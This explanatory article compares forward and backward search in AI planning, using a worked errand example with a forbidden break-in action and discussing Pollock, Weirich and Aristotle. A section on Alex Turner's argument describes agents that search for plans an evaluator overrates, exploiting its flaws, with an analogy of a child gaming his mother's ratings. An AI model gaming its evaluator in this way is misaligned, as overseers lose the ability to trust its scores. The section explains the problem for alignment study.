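# Planning forward over action paths or backward from goals

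## Planning problems and the two directions of search

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can choose a course of action before carrying it out. A planner, usually a computer program, takes a description of the present situation, a list of the agent's possible actions and a definition of success, and computes what the agent should do. Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, date the field to about 1966 and to the wish to give a wheeled robot, Shakey, some autonomy. The Stanford Research Institute produced Shakey's planner, STRIPS, in 1971. A simplified form of the STRIPS notation is still a common way to write planning problems.

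Planners can search in two directions. Forward search starts from the present state and extends sequences of available actions. Backward search, also called regression, starts from the goal and works out what must hold just before it, repeating this step until it reaches the present state. Whether the direction affects what the agent ends up doing is a harder question than it seems, and answering it requires a few precise terms.

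### States, actions and plans

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, as the planner represents it. The designer decides what that description includes. In *Discrete Planning*, Lavalle (2006) gives the example of moving a robot around France, where the states should not record whether certain light bulbs are on in China. Aiello and Georgievski use a smaller example with eight possible states, defined by three yes-or-no facts: whether a person is inside a house, whether the person has the keys, and whether the door is locked.

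An *action* turns one state into another. Its *precondition* is what must be true before the agent can carry it out. Its *effect* is the facts it makes true or false; all other facts stay the same. For example, unlocking a door has the precondition that the person holds the keys, and its effect is that the door is no longer locked. If someone starts indoors, without keys and behind a locked door, the sequence "get the keys, unlock, leave" works because getting the keys makes unlocking possible and unlocking makes leaving possible.

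A *path* is a sequence of actions together with the states it passes through. A *plan* is the sequence of actions alone. In the strict classical sense, a sequence is a plan only if it ends in a state that satisfies the goal. When no goal is compulsory, any sequence the agent can carry out is a plan, including the empty one, in which the agent does nothing.

Classical planning, the simplest and oldest form, assumes that there are finitely many states, the planner knows the starting state completely, every action has one certain result, and nothing changes unless the agent acts. Real situations break all of these assumptions, but they are still a good place to begin because differences between two planners' results cannot come from luck or missing information.

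### Goals and utilities

A *goal* is a condition that the agent either reaches or does not. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes, so it can rank successes against each other and failures against each other.

In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle (1991) call the distinctions that goals make "crude binary" ones. A goal gives no basis for choosing among plans that all achieve it, and no guidance when no plan achieves it. Their example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes with bananas differ in how long the monkey took to get them, how good the bananas are and whether it slipped on a peel along the way. Many of these outcomes are worse for the monkey than many outcomes without bananas. Wellman and Doyle therefore define a goal as a condition that is at least as good to have as to lack, with everything else held equal.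 Reaching a goal may not leave the agent better off, since everything else is seldom equal.

When actions have uncertain results, one planner might pick the plan most likely to achieve its goal, while another picks the plan with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. In *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, Haddawy and Hanks (1998) show that the two planners are guaranteed to agree only when the utility function has just two values, a high one for every outcome in which the goal holds at the end and a low one for every other outcome. A bare goal leaves out any finer preference, such as wanting to achieve the goal with fewer resources or preferring half of it to none, and with such a preference the two planners can disagree. Planning research at the time still worked mostly with bare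 goals. Of the 67 papers that Haddawy and Hanks surveyed from three planning conferences between 1992 and 1996, 55 defined success as simple goal satisfaction.

### The medicine errand

A small invented problem illustrates the difference. An agent is at home, and its neighbour needs a medicine, but the pharmacy is closed. The agent could go to the pharmacy, break in and take the medicine to the neighbour, or it could go to a clinic and bring back a weaker remedy. The problem has five actions and six states, and the letters in the table stand for the states.

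| Action | From | To | Cost | Worth of the state reached | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the closed pharmacy | S (home) | P (at the pharmacy) | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Break in and take the medicine | P | M (medicine in hand) | 1 | 0 | no |
| Take the medicine next door | M | G (neighbour has the medicine) | 1 | 10 | yes |
| Go to the clinic | S | C (at the clinic) | 2 | 0 | yes |
| Bring back the weaker remedy | C | H (neighbour has the weaker remedy) | 1 | 4 | yes |

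*Permissible* here means allowed by the rules that bind the agent, whatever the action would achieve. The break-in is impermissible but possible, because its precondition holds at P. No permissible action leads on from P, since the model has no route from there back to the house or across to the clinic. An agent that has gone to the pharmacy can therefore only break in or halt.

The value of a path is the worth of the state where it ends minus the cost of its actions. This is the standard arithmetic for planning with soft goals, which are conditions that are worth something but not compulsory. In *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (Keyder and Geffner, 2014), the utility of a plan is the sum of the utilities of the soft goals it achieves, minus its total cost. Exactly one path leads to each state of the errand, so there are six paths to consider.

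| Path | Worth | Cost | Value | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (stay home) | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| S-P, then halt | 0 | 1 | -1 | yes |
| S-P-M, then halt | 0 | 2 | -2 | no |
| S-P-M-G | 10 | 3 | 7 | no |
| S-C, then halt | 0 | 2 | -2 | yes |
| S-C-H | 4 | 3 | 1 | yes |

The agent is not allowed to take the path with the highest value, 7. The best permissible path is the clinic trip, which beats staying home by only 1. Keyder and Geffner point out that the best plan in a problem without compulsory goals never has negative utility, because the empty plan, here staying home, is always available. An agent that ends up with -1 would therefore have done better by staying home.

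Without utilities, the planner has only the goal that the neighbour has the medicine, and only state G satisfies it. If the planner may not use the break-in, no plan remains, and staying home, going to the pharmacy for nothing and bringing back the weaker remedy all count as the same failure. A designer could loosen the goal to "the neighbour has some remedy", which the clinic trip would satisfy. But the clinic and pharmacy trips both cost 3, so a planner that only minimizes cost would not favour the medicine even when the pharmacy was open.

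The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. The textbook section *Agent Design Space* distinguishes ordinal preferences, where only the ranking counts, from cardinal ones, where the magnitudes count. If the weaker remedy were worth 2 instead of 4, the agent would still prefer the medicine to the remedy and the remedy to nothing, but the clinic trip would be worth -1, so the agent should stay home.

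A planner built for goals can also handle utilities, as Keyder and Geffner prove by translating the problem. For each soft goal they add a compulsory goal that the planner can meet in either of two ways: by "collecting" it at no cost if the condition holds at the end, or by "forgoing" it at a cost equal to its utility. In the errand, S-P-M-G then costs 3 for its actions plus 4 for forgoing the weaker remedy, or 7 in all. The clinic trip costs 3 plus 10, or 13. Staying home costs 14, and going to the pharmacy and halting costs 15. Each total is 14 minus the value of the path, so the lowest-cost plan in the translated problem is the best plan in the original. A bare goal is a poor guide in the errand because it omits the cost of missing it. The translation also works well in practice. On problems from the 2008 International Planning Competition, the best ordinary cost-minimising planner solved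 78 translated problems, while the best planner built specially for soft goals solved 71 of the originals.

### How each search begins

A forward planner begins at S. The textbook section *Forward Planning* describes its search as a walk through a graph whose nodes are states and whose arcs are the actions possible in each state. Two actions are possible at home, so the planner generates P and C. From P it finds the break-in, and from C it finds the trip back with the weaker remedy. The graph does not depend on the agent's goal.

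Given the goal G, a backward planner starts with the condition that the neighbour has the medicine. The only action that achieves this is taking the medicine next door, which requires the agent to have the medicine in hand. That requirement becomes a *subgoal*, a condition sought because it leads to a further goal. The only action that achieves it is the break-in, which requires being at the pharmacy, which the agent can reach from home. The search ends after three steps without considering the clinic. In backward search, the graph depends on the goal and not on the starting point. The companion section *Regression Planning* notes that the planner uses the initial state only to tell when to stop and to help estimate how far away a subgoal is.

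### Three separate questions

A designer can choose independently which way the search runs, what the planner evaluates, and where the rules apply. These two openings therefore don't show that backward search itself leads to the break-in, or that forward search itself takes the clinic into account.

Forward and backward search differ in direction but are otherwise mirror images. Lavalle obtains backward search by reversing every arrow in the graph, so that searching backward in the original graph is the same as searching forward in the reversed one. He also describes a bidirectional search, which grows one tree from the start and another from the goal until they meet. Direction affects the amount of work. In an example from Aiello and Georgievski, an agent owns ten keys and needs a particular one. A forward planner may try all ten, while a backward planner goes straight to the key named in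 the goal. But a forward planner that has only the goal G will generate the clinic, find that it doesn't help reach G, and choose the break-in, just as the backward planner does. Conversely, the backward planner can find the clinic if its designer gives it H, with its worth of 4, as a second starting point.

A planner can evaluate the end state or the whole path. Haddawy and Hanks observe that simple goal satisfaction depends only on the state of the world when the plan finishes. They contrast this with the *chronicle*, a complete record of how the world might go while the plan runs. Staying home and standing outside the closed pharmacy are both worth 0 if only end states count, but going to the closed pharmacy is worth -1 if the planner also subtracts 1 for the trip.

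In the errand, the costs of the actions add up, but a path can also change how much the goal is worth. In *Evaluative Cognition*, an agent wants a dish of vanilla ice cream, and a friend will provide it if the agent eats a dill pickle first. The plan achieves the goal but is a poor one, because the pickle spoils the ice cream, and a fixed value for "eating ice cream" would not capture that effect.

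An action can be possible and still be forbidden. *Forward Planning* uses "legal actions" to mean only those whose preconditions hold in a state, so breaking into a pharmacy counts as legal if its preconditions hold. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) distinguishes what is possible from what is allowed. It extends the standard planning language so that a designer can state conditions on the whole series of states that a plan visits. The paper gives legal constraints and operating procedures as examples of conditions that every valid plan must respect even though they aren't physical limits.

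Their conditions apply to states, however, which is not quite enough for the errand. "Medicine in hand" describes the same state whether the agent stole the medicine or bought it, so a rule about states would miss the break-in unless the designer added a fact recording it. *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL* (Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala, 2023) instead introduces constraints on the actions in a plan.

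A designer must also decide whether to test each action or the plan as a whole. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) formalise both in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*. Their deontological test passes a plan only if no action in it is intrinsically bad, which rules out S-P-M-G. Their utilitarian test compares the final state with the other states the agent could have reached. They argue against applying a utilitarian standard to each step in isolation, because that would forbid an early loss that a later gain outweighs. For example, the agent is down 2 when it arrives at the clinic and has a net gain only after it brings the remedy back.

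When a rule is applied can matter as much as its content. Suppose the planner uses the utilities in the table. If the designer deletes the break-in from the list of actions before the search starts, the planner chooses the clinic trip, worth 1. If the designer leaves it in and relies on a *step filter*, a check that removes impermissible actions one at a time at the moment of acting, the planner chooses S-P-M-G, worth 7. The agent then goes to the pharmacy, where the filter blocks the break-in, and halts with a utility of -1. Both results are the same whether the planner searches forward or backward.

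## Searching forward and judging whole paths

A forward search keeps a list of paths that it has found but not yet examined. Coles and Smith (2007), in *Marvin*, describe each entry as a pair, made up of a state and the plan that led to it from the start. Marvin is a planner that competed in the Fourth International Planning Competition. The simplest forward search, which examines every path, works as follows:

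1. Put the starting state on the list, paired with the empty plan.
2. Take one entry off the list, calculate the value of its path, and record the path if it is the best so far.
3. For each action whose precondition holds in that state, work out the resulting state, add the action to the end of the plan, and put the new pair on the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty, then return the best path.

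On the medicine errand, a search that always takes the oldest entry first goes through six rounds.

| Round | Path examined | Value | Best so far | Still on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | 0 | S | S-P, S-C |
| 2 | S-P | -1 | S | S-C, S-P-M |
| 3 | S-C | -2 | S | S-P-M, S-C-H |
| 4 | S-P-M | -2 | S | S-C-H, S-P-M-G |
| 5 | S-C-H | 1 | S-C-H | S-P-M-G |
| 6 | S-P-M-G | 7 | S-P-M-G | nothing |

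The search returns the break-in route, worth 7. If the planner records only permissible paths as the best so far, it returns the clinic trip instead. Either way, the planner has to empty the list, because an unexamined path might be worth more. A planner whose only goal was G could stop as soon as it generated G.

### Reachable states and complete histories

Forward search creates only states that the agent can reach. A designer could describe a state in which the neighbour has both remedies, but no sequence of actions leads there, so the planner never generates it. The planner also doesn't need a full graph of the states beforehand. As *Forward Planning* explains, it builds the relevant parts as it searches.

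Because each entry includes the plan so far, the planner can judge the route as well as the end. For example, the plan shows if the medicine was stolen, which the planner couldn't tell from "medicine in hand" alone. *Forward Planning* describes a version that stores only the sequence of actions and works out what is true in a state when it needs to know. This can save memory, but checking a fact takes longer.

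A common shortcut, *multiple-path pruning*, can discard the history of how the agent reached a state, because the planner keeps only the lowest-cost path it has found to each state. Suppose the pharmacy has a night hatch where the agent can buy the medicine at a cost of 3. Two paths now lead to M, one through the break-in at a total cost of 2 and one through the hatch at a total cost of 4. The planner keeps the break-in path. If it checks for impermissible actions only at the end, it then rejects that path and falls back on the clinic trip, worth 1, even though buying and delivering the medicine would have been permissible and worth 5. The designer can avoid this by applying the rule before pruning or by recording in the state how the agent got the medicine.

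### Cutting the search short

Examining every path soon becomes impractical. The robot in the *Forward Planning* example, which delivers coffee and mail, has three possible actions at the start and up to four later. Even with three actions at every step, there are about 3.5 billion sequences of 20 actions.

The philosopher John Pollock's *Against Optimality* describes a puzzle that people find easy but planners could not solve. A table holds 300 blocks, each with its own button. Pressing a button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove that block, which earns $100 if it succeeds. Each block has a 50% chance of being greasy. The arm always removes a clean block but has only a 10% chance of removing a greasy one. The player gets 300 chances to press a button and can pay $1 between presses to see which blocks remain.

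The best plan is to press each button once and never look. A first press earns $53 on average, while another press on a block the player knows is greasy earns only $8. But the player could reach more than 10^744 states of knowledge, and none of the planners Pollock surveyed could solve the problem. Limiting the search to reachable states doesn't help when there are so many of them. Pollock argues that people succeed partly because they consider only the states their own plan might lead to.

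One remedy is to limit the *horizon*, the number of actions the planner looks ahead. On the errand, an agent with a horizon of one action stays home, because both trips have negative value over that single step. With a horizon of two, it finds the clinic trip, worth 1. It needs a horizon of three to find the reward for breaking in. An agent with a shorter horizon therefore behaves permissibly here only because it doesn't look far enough ahead to find that reward.

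The planner can make up for a short horizon by estimating the net gain still available on each unfinished path. From the pharmacy, the best continuation gains 10 and costs 2, so an exact estimate is 8. From the clinic, it gains 4 and costs 1, so the estimate is 3. After subtracting the cost of getting there, the pharmacy scores 7 and the clinic scores 1. With these estimates, the planner makes the same choice by searching one action ahead as by searching three.

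The estimate has to follow the same rules as the search. If the break-in is off limits, P has no future value and the clinic is the better choice. A planner that forbids the break-in but still uses the estimate of 8 will send the agent to the pharmacy, where the only action it's allowed is to halt.

Many planners also replan after each step, carrying out only the first action of the chosen plan and then searching again from the new state. With a horizon of two, the agent goes to the clinic, searches again, and finds that bringing back the remedy adds 3. Replanning lets the agent see further as it moves and respond to surprises. It doesn't help an agent with a horizon of one and no estimates, because that agent never leaves home.

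### Where the estimates come from

A*, a standard search method, always examines the path with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated cost to the goal. It finds a lowest-cost path if the estimates never exceed the true costs. If the goal is G and the estimates are exact, P has an estimated remaining cost of 2, while C has an infinite estimate because it has no route to G. The search goes through P and M to G without examining the clinic. In *Forward Planning*, the estimate for the delivery robot also depends on what the goal requires. For example, if someone wants coffee and the robot has none, the robot must at least travel to the coffee shop and then take three more steps.

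Planners can calculate such estimates automatically. Coles and Smith describe a method that solves an easier version of the problem, in which actions can make facts true but never false, and uses the number of actions in the resulting "relaxed" plan as the estimate. This estimate can be badly wrong. In the relaxed errand, an agent that goes to the pharmacy also remains at home, so it can go to the clinic as well. Getting both remedies to the neighbour then appears to take five actions, even though it's impossible in the original problem.

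FF, an earlier planner on which Marvin builds, uses the relaxed plan to decide which actions to consider. At first it tries only "helpful" actions, those that produce a fact the relaxed plan produces in its first step. With G as the goal, going to the pharmacy is helpful and going to the clinic is not. Like the backward planner, a forward planner with this shortcut ignores the clinic because going there doesn't lead to G.

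FF then moves to the first state it finds with a better estimate. When no neighbouring state is better, it searches more widely until it finds one. If this leads to a dead end, FF starts again from the beginning with a more thorough search. Marvin saves time by storing the action sequences that got it past states with no better neighbour and trying them again later.

Monte Carlo tree search estimates values by sampling. It follows promising actions through the states it has already explored, adds a new state, and plays on from there, often at random. It uses the result to update the average score of each action along the way. Suppose random play on the errand stops half the time whenever it could continue. The average score is 0.75 from P and -0.5 from C, compared with 0 for staying home. So the clinic trip at first seems worse than staying home, although its best continuation totals 1. The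 averages improve as the search samples the better continuations more often. Some game-playing programs, such as AlphaZero, replace random play with a learned estimate of how good a position is.

All these estimates depend on the goal or on rewards for reaching it. A practical forward planner therefore usually starts from the present but uses the goal to guide its search.

### Pollock's case for choosing plans

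Forward search compares whole paths, while classical decision theory compares single actions. It ranks each action A by its expected utility, also called expected value (EV), using the probability of each outcome O given that action:

EV(A) = Σ U(O) × prob(O | A)

Pollock argues that an agent should not choose actions by picking the one with the highest expected value, because good actions often depend on each other. In his main example, an agent has a one-ton truck and wants to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver. The agent could carry both at once, but the load might damage the truck's springs.

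Suppose, with invented numbers, that moving each metal adds 10 points, each trip subtracts 1, and overloading the truck subtracts an expected 5 for damage. Moving either metal alone is worth 9 points and moving both together is worth 14, so the best single action is to overload the truck. But if the agent has time for two trips, moving the metals separately is worth 18. Moving only the gold makes sense as part of that plan, even though overloading scores higher when the agent compares single actions.

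One action can also interfere with another. A delivery robot with a low battery might do best to recharge before delivering a package. But if it decides to use a cheap charging station far from the package's destination, it might do better to deliver first. Pollock concludes that plans are what we should choose between rationally, and that an action is rational because it belongs to a rationally chosen plan.

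A defender of classical decision theory could answer that the value of moving the gold should include the value of the silver trip that will follow. Pollock agrees that actions may have no well-defined value in isolation, but says the theory then can't be applied to them one at a time. In the errand, for example, going to the clinic is worth -2 if the agent stops there and 1 if it brings back the remedy, so the agent can't value going there without assuming whether it will bring the remedy back.

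Evaluating a plan also requires the right kind of probability. Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, discusses an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Suppose 30% of people have the gene, but 60% of smokers do. Smoking is then evidence of having the gene, yet choosing to smoke doesn't change whether someone has it. The agent should use 30% when it evaluates either choice. Pollock's method keeps the probabilities of earlier conditions fixed, inserts the action, and traces its effects forward in time:

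C-PROB_A(O) = Σ PROB(W) × PROB(O | A and W)

Here W ranges over the possible states of the world up to the time of the action. A planner that searches backward from a goal needs this rule for predicting effects just as much as one that searches forward.

### Why there may be no best plan

Pollock argues that even if an agent chooses among plans, the rule of adopting the one with the highest expected value doesn't work, because plans differ in scope.

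He imagines an office robot that must deliver a copy of a document to either of two offices. The plans compete because delivering to both would double the work for no extra benefit. Suppose delivery to the first office is worth 5, delivery to the second is worth 4, and recharging the battery is worth 3. Delivering to the second office and then recharging is worth 7, which is more than the first delivery alone. Adding a recharge to the first plan raises its value to 8, and adding another useful task to the second plan could put it ahead again. If the agent may adopt a plan only when no competitor has a higher expected value, it may never be able to adopt one.

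A rule against comparisons that bring in unrelated tasks would bring back the wrong answer in the two-trip truck case. Pollock argues that the two-trip plan also combines unrelated tasks, since moving the gold and moving the silver serve separate goals.

Another response is to compare only *universal plans*, which cover everything the agent will do for the rest of its existence. Nothing can be added to such a plan, so the problem of scope disappears. But an agent that distinguishes only 300 yes-or-no facts would have to plan for 2^300 (about 10^90) possible situations. Pollock compares this with an estimated 10^78 elementary particles in the universe.

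The argument depends on the agent having an open-ended set of tasks. The errand has only six paths, so a planner can find the best one. Pollock accepts that optimizing can work in such "toy problems", and even for a simple mail-delivery robot. He has in mind agents such as a planetary rover, which learns new facts and acquires new goals as it explores.

### Locally global planning and Weirich's reply

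Pollock calls his alternative *locally global planning*. The agent makes small plans for particular goals but judges each one by its effect on everything else it intends to do. It keeps a *master plan*, which combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. The value of a change C to the master plan M is the difference it makes to the expected value of the whole:

MEV(C, M) = EV(M after the change) - EV(M)

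Making the change is rational if this number is positive. A change can remove plans as well as add them. For example, if a robot truck finds cheaper fuel, it should replace its old refuelling plan, since it can fill its tank only once. The agent starts with an empty master plan and keeps improving it, without expecting to reach the best possible version.

In the errand with the night hatch, an agent that first thinks of the clinic trip should adopt it, for a gain of 1. If it then thinks of buying the medicine, it should switch, for a further gain of 4. Pollock distinguishes this from Herbert Simon's "satisficing", in which an agent sets a threshold and settles for a plan that meets it. Under locally global planning, the agent accepts any plan better than doing nothing, but replaces it when it finds a better one.

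Pollock assumes that the value of two combined plans is usually the sum of their separate values. Without this assumption, an agent would have to reconsider its entire master plan whenever it had a new idea. The agent still has to look for exceptions, such as a plan to recharge a battery that it already intends to replace. Pollock thinks algorithms could find these exceptions but leaves open whether they could do so efficiently. He suggests that the agent find new plans by working backward from goals and then evaluate the complete result.

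In *Thinking about Acting*, Pollock develops the theory at book length, asking what an agent should do given its actual cognitive limits. The philosopher Paul Weirich replied that an agent can respect those limits and still optimize, as long as it chooses only among its salient options, the ones that stand out to it. He argued that this has the advantages of locally global planning without some of its drawbacks. He still recommended that decision theory adopt some of Pollock's ideas about settling for improvements when optimizing among all options is unrealistic.

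The difference matters when the agent thinks of the clinic trip and the hatch purchase at the same time. Pollock's principle permits either change, since both are better than doing nothing, although he also says the better plan is the one that adds more value. An agent that optimizes between the two must choose the purchase. Weirich's position seems stronger here, because an agent that has already compared two plans has no reason to start with the worse one. Pollock's principle is more useful when the agent has found only one plan and doesn't know what else it might find.

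### Turner's objection to maximizing over plans

Pollock doubts that an agent can find the best plan, and Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, worries that an agent that tries will choose a plan it has overrated. The agent can only choose the plan with the highest *estimated* value, and some estimates will be too high. The more plans it considers, the more likely it is to choose one because of such an error. Decision theorists call this the *optimizer's curse*.

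Suppose the best real plan is worth 1, and each of many worthless plans has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being scored at 20 by mistake. If the agent considers three worthless plans, the chance that at least one gets this score is about 0.3%. With 1,000 plans it is about 63%, and with 10,000 it is almost certain. Estimates in a cut-off search have the same problem, since the planner picks out the unfinished paths it overrates. An agent could correct for this by distrusting very high scores, but Turner points out that this requires knowing how large the errors tend to be, and a wide enough search will find mistakes in that estimate too.

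Turner mainly criticizes AI systems whose only aim is to find plans that an evaluator rates highly. He compares a child who wants to work hard and behave well with one who wants to do whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. At first they act alike. As the second child understands his mother better, he discovers that irrelevant things also raise her ratings, such as spending time near a gym teacher she likes. If he became vastly more intelligent, he might find a meaningless string of symbols that made his model of her return an enormous score. He doesn't need to interfere with his real mother, because the flaw is in the evaluation itself.

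Turner doesn't object to planning in general. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun is evaluating plans, but isn't searching for whatever would get the highest possible rating. Turner proposes building agents that care directly about the outcome. An agent that wants diamonds would avoid searching for plans that trick its own judgement, because it could predict that being tricked would get it fewer diamonds.

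Critics replied that this moves the problem to an earlier stage, because someone has to give the agent its values and that process can go wrong as well. A child who was meant to value working hard might instead value difficult challenges, then keep taking harder courses and getting worse grades. To its designer, such an agent is exploiting a mistake, even though it's doing exactly what it wants. Turner answered that values don't need to be perfect to produce good results, whereas an evaluator has to withstand a deliberate search for its flaws. One critic disputed this contrast, arguing that an evaluator can make errors as long as the agent can't exploit them.

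Another critic replied that searching for high-scoring plans has no known safe substitute, and that researchers need to make the method safe because people will use it if it works well. Another thought Turner's argument applied mainly to simple, unchanging evaluators that face an enormous range of plans.

Turner's argument gives a good reason not to combine a very wide search with an unreliable evaluator. It gives less reason to trust a narrow search, because, as one of the critics noted, the result then depends on how the agent came up with its few candidates. An agent that works back from G on the original errand will propose only the break-in, so it will never consider the clinic, even if it evaluates the break-in perfectly.

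## Reasoning backward from goals to subgoals

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle described human deliberation as working backward from a goal. He argues that people deliberate about means, not ends. A doctor takes the goal of healing for granted, as an orator does the goal of persuading, and asks what would bring it about. If several means would work, people look for the easiest and best. If only one would, they ask how to bring that about, and so on until they reach something they can do themselves. Aristotle compares this to analysing a construction in geometry, because in both cases the last step found is the first to carry out. On the medicine errand, that step is the trip to the pharmacy.

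Aristotle adds that people give up the search when they meet an impossibility, such as needing money they can't get. He counts something as possible if we or our friends could bring it about. The break-in is possible in this sense, so people wouldn't give up the search there by his test.

### Means-ends analysis

In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw turned this kind of reasoning into a program, the General Problem Solver (GPS). Its main method, *means-ends analysis*, works as follows:

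1. Compare the current state with the goal and pick out a difference between them.
2. Look up an action that reduces that kind of difference.
3. If the action's preconditions hold, apply it and return to step 1.
4. If they don't hold, make them a subgoal and use the same method to reach it.

Newell and Simon illustrated the method with a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between his current situation and his goal is distance, which a car can reduce. But the car won't start without a new battery, so getting a battery becomes a subgoal. For that he needs a repair shop, and to contact the shop he needs a telephone.

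In the errand example, GPS would reason back from the missing medicine to the break-in, which the agent can't carry out from home. Being at the pharmacy would then become a subgoal. The agent can go there at once, so GPS would apply that action, update the current state to P, and return to the break-in. GPS therefore chooses actions by reasoning backward from the goal, but applies them forward from the current state.

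*Forward Search with Backward Analysis*, by Maliah, Brafman and Shani, describes a more recent planner built on the same idea. After each action, the planner prefers actions that use something the last one produced. If such an action lacks another precondition, the planner reasons backward to find actions that supply it. The first version could miss solutions because it sometimes applied an action that destroyed what a later step needed. A second version also reasons backward from preconditions that already hold, and Maliah and colleagues prove that it finds a plan whenever one exists.

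The method did better than plain forward search on some problems and worse on others. The backward part took a lot of computation because the planner had no good way to rank the actions it found. Estimates based on the current state weren't informative about actions the agent couldn't yet perform.

Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes backward chaining as one way to choose actions by their consequences. A chess program that searches forward through possible moves also chooses by consequences, so an agent can pursue a goal without working backward from it.

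### The regression rule

A pure regression planner doesn't keep track of a current state. It holds only a subgoal, which is a set of facts that must be true, and changes that set one action at a time. Suda (2013), in *Duality in STRIPS planning*, describes each action *a* with three lists: pre(a) for the facts it needs, add(a) for the facts it makes true, and del(a) for the facts it makes false. Working back from a subgoal g through *a* gives a new subgoal g′:

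g′ = (g \ add(a)) ∪ pre(a), provided that del(a) ∩ g = ∅

The planner removes from the subgoal the conditions the action achieves and adds the action's preconditions. It can't use an action that would delete part of the subgoal.

The rule is easy to check. If g′ holds, the action's preconditions hold, so the agent can carry out the action. Every fact in g either comes from the action or was already true as part of g′, and the action deletes none of them, so g holds afterwards.

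Planners usually also require the action to add at least one fact in g. Suda points out that the search would be correct without this test but less efficient. An action that adds nothing in g can only leave the subgoal the same or make it harder.

Applying the rule to the errand requires a list of facts for each action. At the start, the agent is at home and the medicine is on the pharmacy's shelf.

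| Action | Needs | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the pharmacy | at home | at pharmacy | at home |
| Break in and take the medicine | at pharmacy, medicine on shelf | medicine in hand | medicine on shelf |
| Take the medicine next door | medicine in hand | neighbour has medicine | medicine in hand, at pharmacy |
| Go to the clinic | at home | at clinic | at home |
| Bring back the weaker remedy | at clinic | neighbour has remedy | at clinic |

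The search then takes three steps.

| Working back through | Subgoal |
|---|---|
| (the goal itself) | neighbour has medicine |
| Take the medicine next door | medicine in hand |
| Break in and take the medicine | at pharmacy, medicine on shelf |
| Go to the pharmacy | at home, medicine on shelf |

Both facts in the last row are true at the start, so the planner stops and returns the three actions in reverse order. Going to the pharmacy doesn't put the medicine on the shelf, so the fact that the medicine is there stays in the subgoal until the end.

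A subgoal usually stands for many states, and several actions may achieve it. If the pharmacy has a night hatch, the planner can work back from "medicine in hand" to either using the hatch or breaking in. If the designer removes breaking in from the list of actions, the planner still finds the hatch using the same regression rule.

### Why subgoals can't always be pursued one after another

Most goals combine several conditions. In Pollock's *The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents*, lighting a fire with a match requires both a match and tinder. A single action rarely supplies both, so the obvious approach is to plan for each condition separately and combine the plans. But plans that work separately may interfere with each other when combined.

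The standard example is the *Sussman anomaly*, named after Gerald Sussman, who studied planning at MIT in the early 1970s. Blocks A and B are on a table, and block C is on top of A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The agent can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it.

Suppose the agent first moves C to the table and puts A on B. To put B on C, it then has to take A off again, which undoes the first subgoal. If it starts by putting B on C instead, it needs only one move, but A is now at the bottom of the pile. To free A, it has to take B off C, which undoes the subgoal it just achieved.

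The shortest solution is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. The first and last moves belong to the plan for getting A onto B, while the middle move achieves the other subgoal. The agent can't find this solution by finishing one subgoal before starting the other.

A regression planner can find it by keeping both conditions in the same subgoal. If the last move puts B on C, then just before that move A must be on B while nothing is on B, which is impossible. So the last move must put A on B. Before that, B must be on C, and A must be on the table with nothing on A or B. The planner then works back through the move that puts B on C and gets a subgoal with A and B on the table and nothing on any of the three blocks. Working back through the move that takes C off A gives the starting arrangement. The anomaly is therefore an objection to handling subgoals separately, and a forward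 planner that did so would have the same problem.

In a similar example from *Regression Planning*, a robot must satisfy Sam's wish for coffee and also end up holding coffee. Delivering Sam's coffee can't be the last step, because it leaves the robot without any. The rule excludes that order, so the robot picks up its own coffee last.

Planners can also avoid the problem by leaving the order of steps open. Pollock's example is a plan for baking bread that includes turning on the oven and fetching the flour. If the planner fixes an arbitrary order too soon, it may have to change it when it adds other steps. In the blocks problem, a planner that hasn't fixed the order can insert the move of B onto C between the other two moves.

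Conventional planners check that two plans don't interfere with each other before proposing to combine them. Pollock argues that an agent in a complex environment can't always do this, because it may have no way to compute every possible conflict. He recommends that the agent propose the combined plan provisionally, then withdraw or repair the plan if the agent discovers a conflict.

### Subgoals that no plan can reach

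A planner that keeps the conditions together can produce combinations that could never occur. Suppose the goal in the errand is for the neighbour to have both remedies, which is impossible. A forward planner stops after visiting the six reachable states, while a backward planner using the table of actions above generates eleven different subgoals, counting the goal itself, before it runs out of new ones.

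The agent can't reach any of the eleven subgoals, because from any of them it could reach the goal, which is unreachable. Three require the agent to be in two places at once. The planner doesn't reject these immediately, because the action lists don't include a rule that an agent at home can't also be at the clinic. *Regression Planning* notes that such restrictions are often only implicit in the starting state and the effects of actions, and that it can be hard to tell whether a subgoal is achievable.

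A designer can supply the missing knowledge. For example, if location is a single variable with only one value at a time, the planner can immediately discard the three subgoals that put the agent in two places. It would still keep others, such as having the medicine in hand while at the clinic. That subgoal isn't contradictory, but no sequence of actions in the errand leads to it.

### Why forward planners took the lead

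By around 2000, planners such as HSP and FF were showing how well forward search could work with automatically calculated estimates. *The GRT Planning System* (Refanidis and Vlahavas, 2011; first published in 2001) compares several planners of this period by the directions in which they search and calculate their estimates.

Backward search seems to have an advantage in estimating distances. HSPr, a regression version of HSP, estimates the distance from the start to each fact once. It can reuse these estimates throughout the search because every subgoal has to be reached from the same start. HSP and FF search forward, so they have to recalculate the remaining distance from each new state they visit, which takes up a significant part of their running time.

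Refanidis and Vlahavas nevertheless think planning forward is generally better, both for searching and for calculating estimates. When the goal describes only part of a state, working backward tends to produce invalid states and facts that the agent can't reach.

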